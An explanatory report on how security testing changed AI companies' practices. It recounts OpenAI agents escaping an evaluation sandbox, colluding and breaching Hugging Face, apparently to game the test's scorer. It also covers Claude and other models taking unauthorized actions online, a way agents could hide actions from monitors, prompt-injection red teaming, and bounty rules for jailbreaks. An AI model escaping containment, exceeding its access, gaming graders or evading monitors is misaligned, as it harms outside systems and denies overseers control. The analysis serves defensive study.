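In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept the agents off the internet, and switched off its usual safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. The test accidentally revealed that the sandbox could not hold the agents.

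OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists by date what its staff knew beforehand. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others through a shared service, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the shared service, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it.

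OpenAI then quickly blocked the routes it knew about, rebuilt the service and reported a vulnerability to JFrog, which makes the software. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the next day agents had found another way onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 19 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach the next day and said so publicly on 21 July, about eight weeks after one of its teams had seen the early signs.

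On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI found the cause, repaired its own system and told the vendor, which was a good response by the usual measures of vulnerability handling. But it patched particular routes, and the agents needed only one that it had missed. Requiring a sandbox to withstand a deliberate attack before evaluations could restart might have covered that route as well. The leaders who handled the July response also did not understand the agents' messages to one another or why they mattered, although the May team had already seen some of those messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

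### The rules OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, required stronger isolation for all work in the affected research environment and cut off that work's outbound network access. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that staff used the pause to secure and attack the research environments, and that this work set research back significantly.

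The more lasting change was to expand monitoring. OpenAI already used automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of dangerous intentions, but had not run them on the evaluations involved in the breach. It now requires these monitors in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. For models of the more capable Astra class, it requires them whenever the models have access to tools.

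OpenAI also introduced a rule that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the run continued because nobody saw sufficient reason to stop it, but under the new rule doubt would be a reason to stop. This is the clearest match between a mistake and a rule in OpenAI's account, and good evidence that one led to the other. The rule still depends on people following it under pressure to finish a run, and OpenAI says only that it expects them to.

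OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But it improved those monitors using the kinds of behaviour it had found in this incident, so they may still miss the next one. In August, OpenAI was still developing two of the other measures, a scale for deciding which behaviour staff must escalate and a tool for halting evaluations across the company.

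The breach does not explain every change. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives two reasons for the August measures: the breach and early evidence that Astra might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyberattack capability. OpenAI might therefore have tightened its security for Astra even if its agents had never left the sandbox. Its post of 18 August supports this reading for at least one rule, saying that OpenAI requires its strictest safeguards for Astra because of what Astra may be able to do, and applies them to all other cyber work too. The 30-minute rule is easier to attribute to the breach because it corrects a decision that staff made in June.

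### Anthropic's halted evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents that the company had reported on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without cyber safeguards in an outside tester's environment, which had internet access by mistake. On 4 August AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during AISI's own tests, in which it had deliberately given the model internet access.

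In this unusual case, a finding at one developer led to discoveries at another. The information spread through a public announcement and might not have spread if Hugging Face had missed the intrusion.

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. During the pause, it built a classifier that detects a model trying to leave a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It moved high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes and searched recent transcripts for other failures. The search found sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, but none that had led to an external compromise.

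By 31 August outside evaluations had restarted under new conditions. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to certain practices. Most of these practices correspond closely to known failures.

| What had gone wrong | What Anthropic asked outside testers to do |
|---|---|
| An environment had internet access by mistake | Block internet access by default and verify the settings before each evaluation |
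| Claude's instructions said it had no internet access when it did | Tell the model what it must not do, instead of describing what it supposedly cannot do |
| A fictional target had the same name as a real website | List the permitted targets, actions and networks in every prompt |
| Agents at OpenAI looked for ways around tasks they could not solve | Confirm that each task has a solution |
| Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact | Monitor every run live and end it if the model goes out of scope |

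Anthropic does not credit OpenAI's incident for the practice on unsolvable tasks, but OpenAI had published evidence for it five days earlier. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700)).

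The new practices are external policy, and Anthropic had them in place about a month after disclosing the incidents. The practices closely match the failures, which is strong evidence that the failures prompted them, because a general wish for better security would not have led anyone to specify how to word a prompt.

Much of the other security work in the same post came from a company-wide effort to harden its systems that Anthropic began in early April. It redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. Anthropic says that most of these measures came before the July incidents and were prompted by the growing abilities of its models and its own growing use of agents. It also says that its internal security did not contribute to the incidents of 30 July, which took place on someone else's systems.

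In April, Anthropic also froze changes to its training environments, the tasks on which models practise, for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for faults, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and reinstated them only after repairs. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated warnings as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. In OpenAI's case in June, people also dismissed a problem that an automated system had detected.

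To test one possible cause of the behaviour, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that rewarded cheating, then put it in simulations that borrowed details from the AISI and OpenAI incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. This is better evidence than a sequence of dates because the before-and-after comparison isolates the effect of the extra training. The result is a good reason for Anthropic to repair such environments, but it cannot show that they caused the July incidents, and Anthropic does not believe that they were the only cause.

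### OpenAI's second pause and the October restart

OpenAI halted training of its most capable models again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed, on 25 September, that agents searching government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. The timing suggests that these incidents led to the halt.

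OpenAI later gave a different reason for the pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company paused after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start of the pause at 20 September, five days before the disclosure about government websites. OpenAI may have stopped some of the work on the 20th and the rest later, in which case both events could have contributed. Anyone relying only on the newspaper's timeline would have linked the pause to the wrong finding, or to only part of the cause.

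Before the restart on 7 July, OpenAI had repaired the routes that agents had already used, but this time it first looked for others. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, describes offline environments for training and evaluation. OpenAI's strongest models tried to break out of these environments and found previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software, as well as mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its own services. OpenAI says that it patched the software, tightened its network limits and notified the vendors before it resumed training.

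One of these findings also led to a repair outside OpenAI. The agents discovered a vulnerability in Brotli, a data compression tool that popular web software uses. Brotli's developers had corrected the error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. After OpenAI told them, they released updated versions and published a record of the flaw. Since the fix had existed for months, OpenAI's report probably helped mainly by making clear that a release was urgent. The updated versions are public, so this repair is easier to verify than a change inside a company.

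OpenAI's network limits and monitors are harder to check. On 22 October METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, which matters because OpenAI's August rules depend heavily on it. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

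### Findings that companies do not publish

Every example in the two 2025 posts ends with a fix or with work on one. An outsider cannot tell whether both companies fix nearly everything that government testers find or chose examples that ended well.

A simple model shows how much this choice could matter. Let p be the share of findings that lead to a change, a the chance that a company publishes a finding of that kind, and b the chance that it publishes a finding that changed nothing. The share of published cases that end in a change is then

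pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of 100 findings lead to a change, and that the company publishes 80% of those but only 5% of the rest. It then publishes 16 findings that led to a change and four that did not, so the published share that led to a change is 80%, while the true share is 20%. The 2025 posts do not give the numbers needed to correct for this. OpenAI comes closest by citing "more than a dozen" reports from AISI, but it does not say how many led to no change.

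The institutes could supply the missing counts, but they test these systems under voluntary agreements and have reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. The companies can also reduce their access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI until after its release. AISI may still find problems in a released model, but too late to influence its safeguards at launch.

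The Hugging Face case is valuable because OpenAI did not have a free choice about whether to publish it. The victim had already gone public and called the police. The case is a rare documented example of a finding that changed nothing at the time, because OpenAI's staff let the run continue after the alert of 27 June. People outside OpenAI would probably not have heard of that decision if the agents had never reached another company.

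OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which the company published on its own initiative, reads very differently. It appeared on 20 July, the day OpenAI connected its agents to the breach. It describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. This is a useful example of failures becoming tests for later models, and the account may be entirely accurate. It is also the kind of case a company would most like to publish, because it shows a problem, the company's response and the resulting improvement.

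The well-known cases may be a small sample, with many more unpublished. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times. Public accounts name only a handful of them. The figure is not a count of serious findings, because several organisations may have been part of one incident and some of the activity may have been trivial.

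Independent investigators can correct part of this bias. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside check on any of these cases. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices and studied about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. When they reported that their data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a fuller set.

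METR also reached a somewhat different diagnosis from OpenAI's. OpenAI's technical report stresses that the agents were trying to find solutions online. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, because most believed it would reject answers they had obtained by cheating. This difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them.

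METR cannot confirm what OpenAI changed afterwards. OpenAI's planned fixes, its own investigation and the earlier warnings from training were outside the agreed scope, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. The Decoder reports that, for a full investigation of such an incident, METR would want to run the models itself, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

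METR's investigators also disclose in a footnote that they knew a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that this concern influenced their judgement when they drafted and edited the report and negotiated the redactions.

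## Continuous testing inside AI companies

Continuous testing lets a company look for weaknesses before an incident or outside review reveals them, and check that they stay fixed. Some tests examine how a model behaves, such as whether it obeys instructions hidden in an email, while others examine the ordinary software and computers around it. AI models can carry out the attacks in both kinds of test, so readers can easily mistake a company's figures about its servers for evidence about its chatbot.

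### Repeated rounds at Microsoft and Salesforce

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) review more than 80 operations since 2021. They recommend "break-fix cycles", in which testers attack a system, developers repair it and the testers attack again, until it withstands a wide range of attacks. Microsoft used this method on its Phi-3 language models. They argue that one round is not enough, partly because a repair can introduce new risks. They do not expect repeated rounds to make a system unbreakable, but aim to make breaking it cost more than an attacker would gain.

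The team also found conventional security flaws. One video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool, which an attacker could have exploited with a specially made video to reach internal resources. Testers who only read the model's replies would have missed this. Microsoft released a tool called PyRIT that automates many attacks, but Bullwinkel and colleagues still want people to judge harms that depend on expert knowledge, language or culture.

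A small contest at the business software company Salesforce led to further rounds of testing. *Ethical Hacking Practices Prove Successful in Building Trusted AI Products*, by Cha, Lugo and Tan, describes how employees attacked Agentforce for Developers, an assistant that writes code. Salesforce calls this an internal bug bounty, but it was closer to a contest because only the highest-scoring submission earned a cash prize. Some entrants explored whether the assistant might give undue weight to customers' gender when asked for code to predict purchases. The winner was an engineer who already worked on product vulnerabilities.

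Salesforce's responsible AI team then looked for risks that the submissions had not covered well. It wrote adversarial prompts by hand under six headings, including truthfulness, privacy and fairness. The team worked with the product's developers to narrow these headings to criteria that suited a coding assistant, such as leaks of sensitive content and bias against protected groups, and tested again. An outside vendor also attacked the product. The criteria are probably the most useful result, because the team can apply them to later versions, whereas a prize-winning prompt may stop working after an update.

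Cha and colleagues report that new guardrails cut problematic outputs from adversarial prompts by 90%, but they give neither the starting rate nor the number of prompts. The rate could have fallen from 50% to 5% or from 2% to 0.2%. If the team measured the improvement on the same prompts it had used to design the guardrails, the figure probably overstates how well the guardrails handle new prompts.

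### Automated attackers and retraining

Writing prompts by hand is slow, so Google DeepMind continuously runs attack programs against past, current and upcoming versions of its Gemini models (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*). In the paper's test, Gemini has a conversation with a user that contains private information, then reads an email from an attacker. The attack program repeatedly rewrites the email, using feedback on how well each attempt worked, to get Gemini to send the information to the attacker.

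Several defences that did well against a fixed set of attacks did much worse once the program could adapt its attacks to them. DeepMind also used the attacks to train Gemini 2.5 to ignore injected instructions and carry on with the user's request. This made the model harder to hijack, but some attacks still worked.

OpenAI uses a similar method for the agent in its Atlas browser, which can read pages and click on things for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to find successful injections. The model can send a draft attack to a simulator, which returns the agent's likely reasoning and actions, and can then revise the draft several times. In the main example, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office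 reply, the agent reads the planted email and sends the user's boss a letter of resignation.

OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against the most effective attacks and uses records of the attacks to improve its monitors and other protections outside the model. The company says its automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. That is a good reason to run such a program alongside human testers, but it doesn't show how many of the human testers' discoveries the program would have missed.

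The standard formula for this kind of training also shows its main limit:

min over θ of E[max over a in A of L(θ, x, a)]

Here x is a task, A is the set of attacks the program can find, and L is the harm that attack a does on that task when the model has settings θ. The inner part of the formula is the harm from the worst attack on each task, and training adjusts θ to reduce the average of that harm, E. The formula leaves out any attack outside A. For instance, if the simulator has no calendar, the program cannot find attacks that depend on one. Real programs also sometimes miss the worst attack in A.

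Outside contests provide a partial check. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the generation that DeepMind trained in this way, did worst in Gray Swan's contest on indirect prompt injection. That result is consistent with the improvement DeepMind reported, because DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 with its own earlier models, not with competitors' models. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will probably never be fully solved.

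### OpenAI's security sprint

In 2026 OpenAI ran a large internal security sprint on its software and infrastructure. AI models did much of the testing, but the sprint did not examine how those models answer users. A low error rate in the results is therefore not evidence of how easily someone can jailbreak ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes an internal "code red" that took precedence over everything except critical business operations. More than 250 people worked on over 100 service areas. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence*, OpenAI assigned a quarter of its product engineers to the work. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to investigate findings, reproduce vulnerabilities in isolated environments and prepare patches.

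Teams closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. OpenAI was still listing its systems and gathering existing findings into one backlog, so many of the 53 had probably already been reported. If so, the first day mainly shows how much a company can repair when it takes engineers off their other work. The count may also include issues that turned out to need no repair.

After the sprint, OpenAI began to build a permanent process that it calls the Defense Factory. Agents first compile an inventory that links each service exposed to the internet with its code and its owner. They scan the code for possible vulnerabilities and add reports from other sources. They then try to reproduce each problem in an isolated copy of the software, because concluding from the code that an attack should work does not count as validation. Agents assign each confirmed vulnerability to a named owner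 and prepare a patch. People review the patch before it goes live, and someone checks the repaired system.

OpenAI says it is "building towards" this loop, and its detailed diagrams still label the automatic checks on live systems as proposed. The sprint showed why such checks matter: engineers had merged some patches into the source code but had not yet deployed them to all the machines that needed them. A tracker that marks a problem as solved when the patch is merged would be wrong about those machines. OpenAI ran a small trial of follow-up checks and then expanded it. It has kept the automatic reopening of issues switched off while it works out how to allow for normal deployment delays.

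OpenAI automated the work gradually, starting with small batches that people reviewed. In *The Defender's Window*, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggests that other companies take a similar approach. They would start with an agent that can only read code or old alerts, while a person makes every decision. Much later, the agent might close narrowly defined false alarms by itself.

He also says that producing more findings that people must validate is an "anti-goal." For example, ChatGPT found 13 issues on his website in about 15 minutes, but he thinks many of them were probably not exploitable on their own. A company with thousands of services could easily overwhelm its engineers with findings like these.

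OpenAI ran a similar sprint on software that other people maintain. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the first five days of OpenAI's Patch the Planet project produced hundreds of issues and dozens of merged patches. The sprint also created reusable testing tools, including some for fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of malformed input to see whether it crashes. A human security engineer reviews every finding before it reaches a project's maintainers, who would otherwise have to sort out the false alarms.

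### What OpenAI's percentages measure

OpenAI published five percentages from the sprint and the process that grew out of it, without the totals behind them.

| Figure | What it measures | What is unclear about the total |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | Findings that repeated another finding | Whether it covers the whole backlog or only the batches that agents triaged |
| 19.5% | Findings that agents reproduced in running software | Whether it includes duplicates and services that OpenAI could not yet run in isolation |
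| 0.81% | False positives left after validation | Whether it is a share of confirmed findings or of harmless ones |
| 90.6% | Ownership assignments that were accepted | Whether it includes ambiguous cases that people handled |
| 0.53% | Fixes that OpenAI later rolled back | Whether it counts merged patches or only deployed ones |

The 37% is partly a result of OpenAI combining new scans with existing reports, which meant that a flaw several sources had noticed appeared several times. Even so, duplicates cause real trouble, and OpenAI stopped sending findings to teams until it had become better at removing duplicates.

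The 19.5% may leave out real vulnerabilities that nobody has managed to test properly, so the other 80.5% were not necessarily false alarms. OpenAI started with selected services that it could run repeatedly, and had to sort out missing components before it could tell a failed attack from a failed test.

The 0.81% false-positive rate could mean two things. If it is the share of reproduced findings that later prove wrong, a batch of 1,000 findings with 195 reproduced would contain one or two mistakes among the 195. In statistics, a false-positive rate usually means the share of harmless cases that a test wrongly flags. Under that definition, if all 805 unreproduced findings are harmless, there would be between six and seven mistakes among the 195, or about 3.4%. Engineers would save a lot of time in either case. Neither figure measures how many real vulnerabilities the validation step rejected,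 which matters more to an attacker.

The rounded rates set minimums for the missing totals. A rate above zero requires at least one error, and one error in 122 cases would round to 0.82%, so the 0.81% rate must come from at least 123 cases. By the same reasoning, the 0.53% rate must come from at least 187 fixes. If OpenAI saw only one false positive in 123 cases, the 95% Wilson interval would run from about 0.1% to 4.5%. With a hundred false positives in about 12,300 cases, the interval would be much narrower.

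The rollback figure mostly measures whether patches broke something. Engineers roll back a patch that crashes a service, but they may never notice one that leaves the hole open. Counting patches that were merged but not deployed would also make the rate look better, because those patches cannot cause a crash. The 90.6% figure measures how often teams accepted findings. A team that accepts a finding agrees that the problem is its responsibility, but may still take months to repair it. OpenAI warns that accepted work and progress in a ticket system do not prove a fix.

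### How OpenAI stores the lessons

Many software projects have a file called SECURITY.md, where outsiders can usually find instructions for reporting a vulnerability. OpenAI uses files with this name for shared notes about its systems. Its agents read them at every step of the loop and add what they learn, so later runs can focus on changes and unresolved risks.

Suppose a scan finds that an internal service trusts every request that comes through a certain gateway. A patch fixes that one service. If someone then writes in SECURITY.md that no service may rely on the gateway to check a user's identity, agents can look for the same mistake in every service. That rule is a small piece of internal policy, even though mainly programs read it.

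Shared notes can also spread errors. If a file wrongly records that attackers cannot reach a service from the internet, later scans may barely check that service. An occasional scan without the notes would help catch such mistakes.

OpenAI also changed its severity rules. The agents' early ratings were too broad and varied with the wording of their instructions, so OpenAI numbered the versions of its rubric and prompts and recorded which priority human reviewers expected for particular findings and why. When someone edits the rubric, the agents can rate those findings again, and reviewers can see whether the new ratings are closer to their own.

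The sprint also produced what OpenAI calls skills, written procedures that agents follow for tasks such as validating a finding or checking a fix. For each validated problem, Brockman recommends adding a regression test, a small program that repeats the check whenever the code changes. Engineers who have never heard of the original vulnerability will then get a warning if it returns.

This is fairly good evidence that testing changed OpenAI's internal rules, because OpenAI names the problems with the ratings and the changes that addressed them. But OpenAI does not quote the rubric or the SECURITY.md files in its account, so outsiders cannot judge whether the new rules are better.

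### Outside researchers and the missing baseline

OpenAI chose which figures from the sprint to publish, and it has a commercial interest in them because they also advertise its products. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) reports that customers can now use a preview of Defense Factory and apply for Red Team, a companion product that attacks web applications and checks incoming bug bounty reports.

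The lack of a baseline is a more serious problem. OpenAI does not say how many fixes it used to roll back, how long urgent issues used to stay open or what the same 250 people could have done without AI. Almost any tool would look productive after a company moved that many people onto one job. OpenAI could have split part of its backlog at random and had engineers work on one half with Codex and the other half without it. This would have been awkward during an emergency but would be feasible now that the process is permanent.

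OpenAI does not address this objection directly. It says that people review consequential changes and independently verify deployed fixes, and it promises a more technical account. It has also invited outsiders to look for what its own teams missed. On 2 November 2026, it announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would join its staff in challenging its defences during its next internal sprint.

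Four days later, OpenAI announced separate work with another security firm, Hacktron (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services*, 2026). Zhang, Hacktron's chief executive, says in *Partnering with OpenAI* that the firm's researchers will concentrate on the connections between OpenAI's systems and outside services. They will also get broader access to OpenAI's models through Daybreak Red, a version for authorised security work. Zhang notes that the partnership follows Hacktron's work in OpenAI's bug bounty programme.

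That work included a successful break-in. Jungco (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours*, reports that the researchers reached OpenAI's internal systems in under 72 hours by combining a flaw in a forum with a weakness in the company's single sign-on, which lets people use one login for many services. Headlines on Hacktron's press page, *メディア*, date the attack to 25 July and put the reward at $6,500. OpenAI's account of the sprint gives no dates, so we can't tell from the break-in whether the sprint worked, but outsiders could still find a serious route into the company that summer. The new partnership makes sense in light of the attack, because it depended on a connection between two systems.

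Outside researchers could help OpenAI estimate how much its own search has missed. Suppose OpenAI finds n₁ vulnerabilities in a system, outsiders find n₂ and m appear on both lists. If the searches are independent and all the vulnerabilities are equally easy to find, the total is roughly

n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way. For example, if OpenAI listed 60 vulnerabilities, outsiders listed 20, and 15 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 80. The two lists together would contain 65, leaving about 15 that nobody had found.

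Cathedral's researchers, however, will use OpenAI's models, as OpenAI's engineers did, so the two groups are likely to find many of the same vulnerabilities and miss the same ones. That would increase m and make the estimate of unfound vulnerabilities too low. Hacktron's July attack was a more independent test because it used a rival company's model. OpenAI would learn more from the next sprint if it let some of the outsiders choose their own tools.

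In a European review, outsiders checked such findings. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, examined 27 software projects with AI models from OpenAI and others. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed 95% of them. The total behind this percentage is known, and the maintainers were not selling the models. But the figure covers only the issues they assessed, in software that OpenAI does not run, so it is stronger evidence for the general method than for the results of OpenAI's sprint.

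## What the records of bug bounty programmes show

In 2018, researchers studying malicious uses of AI asked whether bug bounties, which software companies already offered for security holes, would spread to AI systems. They also asked whether governments or charities could fund bounties when a developer would not or could not, as with popular machine-learning software developed at universities. In 2020, another group, which wanted outsiders to be able to check developers' claims about their systems, recommended that developers try bounties for bias and safety problems.

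The 2020 group thought a developer might sometimes pay for a problem it could not yet fix, because users would still benefit from knowing about it. It also warned that a bounty with private reports gives outsiders little assurance unless the developer has explicit rules for handling those reports promptly. The public programmes that OpenAI and Google later built are narrower. Both companies pay mainly for problems that an engineer can fix and that could harm someone other than the person who found them. Their announcements include little about how they handle the reports.

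### OpenAI's three bounties

OpenAI opened a security bounty in April 2023 for ordinary vulnerabilities in its products and infrastructure. In March 2026 it added a public safety bounty for ways of abusing its AI products that might not count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It had also run private bounties for jailbreaks on dangerous biological topics, and in July it made the one for its GPT-5.5 model permanent (OpenAI, 2026).

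| | Security bounty | Safety bounty | Biology bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | The public | The public | Researchers whom OpenAI accepts and who sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| What earns a reward | Vulnerabilities in products and infrastructure | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, ways around account restrictions | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a predefined biosafety challenge |
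| Top reward | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | $7,500 | $50,000 |

In March 2025, OpenAI raised its top reward for a security vulnerability from $20,000 to $100,000 for exceptional critical findings. The post announcing the increase, *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), also describes how the security firm SpecterOps continuously attacks OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems, so OpenAI evidently did not see the larger bounty as a substitute for red teaming.

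When OpenAI raised its top reward to $100,000, it had rewarded 209 submissions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). A year later, Infosecurity Magazine reported a total of 409. The rate therefore rose from about nine rewards a month to about 17. The increase is too large to be chance, but the higher top reward may not have caused it. OpenAI also had new products for researchers to attack, and for five weeks in spring 2025 it paid bonuses for access-control flaws, such as a bug that lets one user open another's files. If the $100,000 offer had attracted better researchers, critical findings should have increased faster than minor ones, but the two totals are not broken down by severity.

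The maximum reward is also a poor guide to what researchers usually earn. Hacktron received $6,500 for breaking into OpenAI's internal systems, 6.5% of the maximum at the time.

In November 2026 OpenAI also raised its ordinary rewards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* reports that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. A critical vulnerability in ChatGPT, Codex or OpenAI's developer platform can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. For most researchers these increases matter more than the $172,000 maximum, which can only be reached with bonuses because the base reward for an exceptional finding is still at most $100,000.

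OpenAI pays one bonus for high-quality reports. It says a reliable demonstration helps its engineers isolate the bug, see when an attacker could exploit it and understand its impact. Researchers can also earn larger bonuses as they rise through a five-tier loyalty scheme, and OpenAI plans short campaigns with separate bonus pools for newly launched features. Anyone who received a reward in the 30 days before the announcement will get the difference if the new terms would have paid more. This rule is sensible because researchers who suspect that rewards will rise might otherwise hold back their reports.

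### The safety bounty and the 50% rule

OpenAI designed the safety bounty mainly to find problems with agents. A researcher can earn a reward by showing that text from an attacker reliably hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak private information. OpenAI also accepts reports of agents doing forbidden things at scale on OpenAI's website, and of other harmful actions if the harm is plausible and material. The top reward is $7,500, according to Quinn at the technology site Digit.

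The bounty also covers ways of evading bans and other account restrictions. AISI could not test account bans in its work on OpenAI's biological safeguards, although that collaboration was much closer than a bounty.

The security and safety teams triage reports together and can move a report from one programme to the other, so a report submitted on the wrong form is not lost. The programme it ends up in can affect the reward, since the maximum is over 13 times higher in the security programme.

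A hijacking attack must work at least half the time to qualify, which makes reports easier for the triage team to check. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* reports that, without such a rule, staff cannot tell whether an attack failed because they made a mistake, because the report is wrong or because the attack works only once in a hundred tries. Five tries give a 97% chance of seeing an attack succeed if it works half the time, but an attack that works 1% of the time needs about 345 tries for the same chance.

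Establishing that the rate is at least 50% is harder. If the triage team tried each attack ten times and accepted those with at least five successes, an attack with a true rate of 40% would qualify about 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would fail to qualify about 17% of the time. With a hundred tries and a threshold of 50 successes, both errors would happen less than 3% of the time. OpenAI did not specify the number of tries in its announcement, although that number could determine whether a researcher gets paid.

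The rule is also a poor measure of danger. The expected number of victims is the number of people an attack reaches multiplied by its success rate. An attack that works 5% of the time on 10,000 people has 500 expected victims, ten times as many as one that works half the time on 100 people. Sending another thousand emails costs an attacker almost nothing. OpenAI can fix flaws it does not pay for, but only if someone reports them. As it trains its agents to resist injections, more of the remaining attacks will probably work less than 50% of the time, and researchers will have less reason to report them even if they are still dangerous.

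A sliding scale would be better than a 50% rule. OpenAI could ask for logs from a fixed number of tries, set a much lower minimum success rate, and pay more for attacks that work more often or reach more people. The triage team would have to run more tests, so OpenAI might reasonably keep a high threshold for attacks that could do only minor harm.

### Paying for some jailbreaks and not others

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from the public safety bounty. Its examples are a model using rude language or returning information that is easy to find with a search engine. It may make an exception for a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A researcher who found a serious problem with no fix would struggle to meet the second condition, whereas the 2020 proposal had allowed for paying in such cases.

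Google explains in more detail why it excludes jailbreaks. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the user who wrote it, so its harm to other users is hard to judge. Google rewards only the first person to report a bug, but it has no good way to decide whether two differently worded jailbreaks are the same. A model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, so Google could keep paying for them without ever fixing them all.

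These are good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak. They apply much less to a jailbreak that gives a user working help with a biological weapon, because the victims would be other people, even though the conversation took place in the attacker's own session. OpenAI chooses the challenge in advance, so it doesn't have to decide from scratch how serious each jailbreak is, although it still has to use its judgement about smaller awards for partial success. Only universal jailbreaks earn the full reward, so a researcher cannot make a living by rewording one trick for each question.

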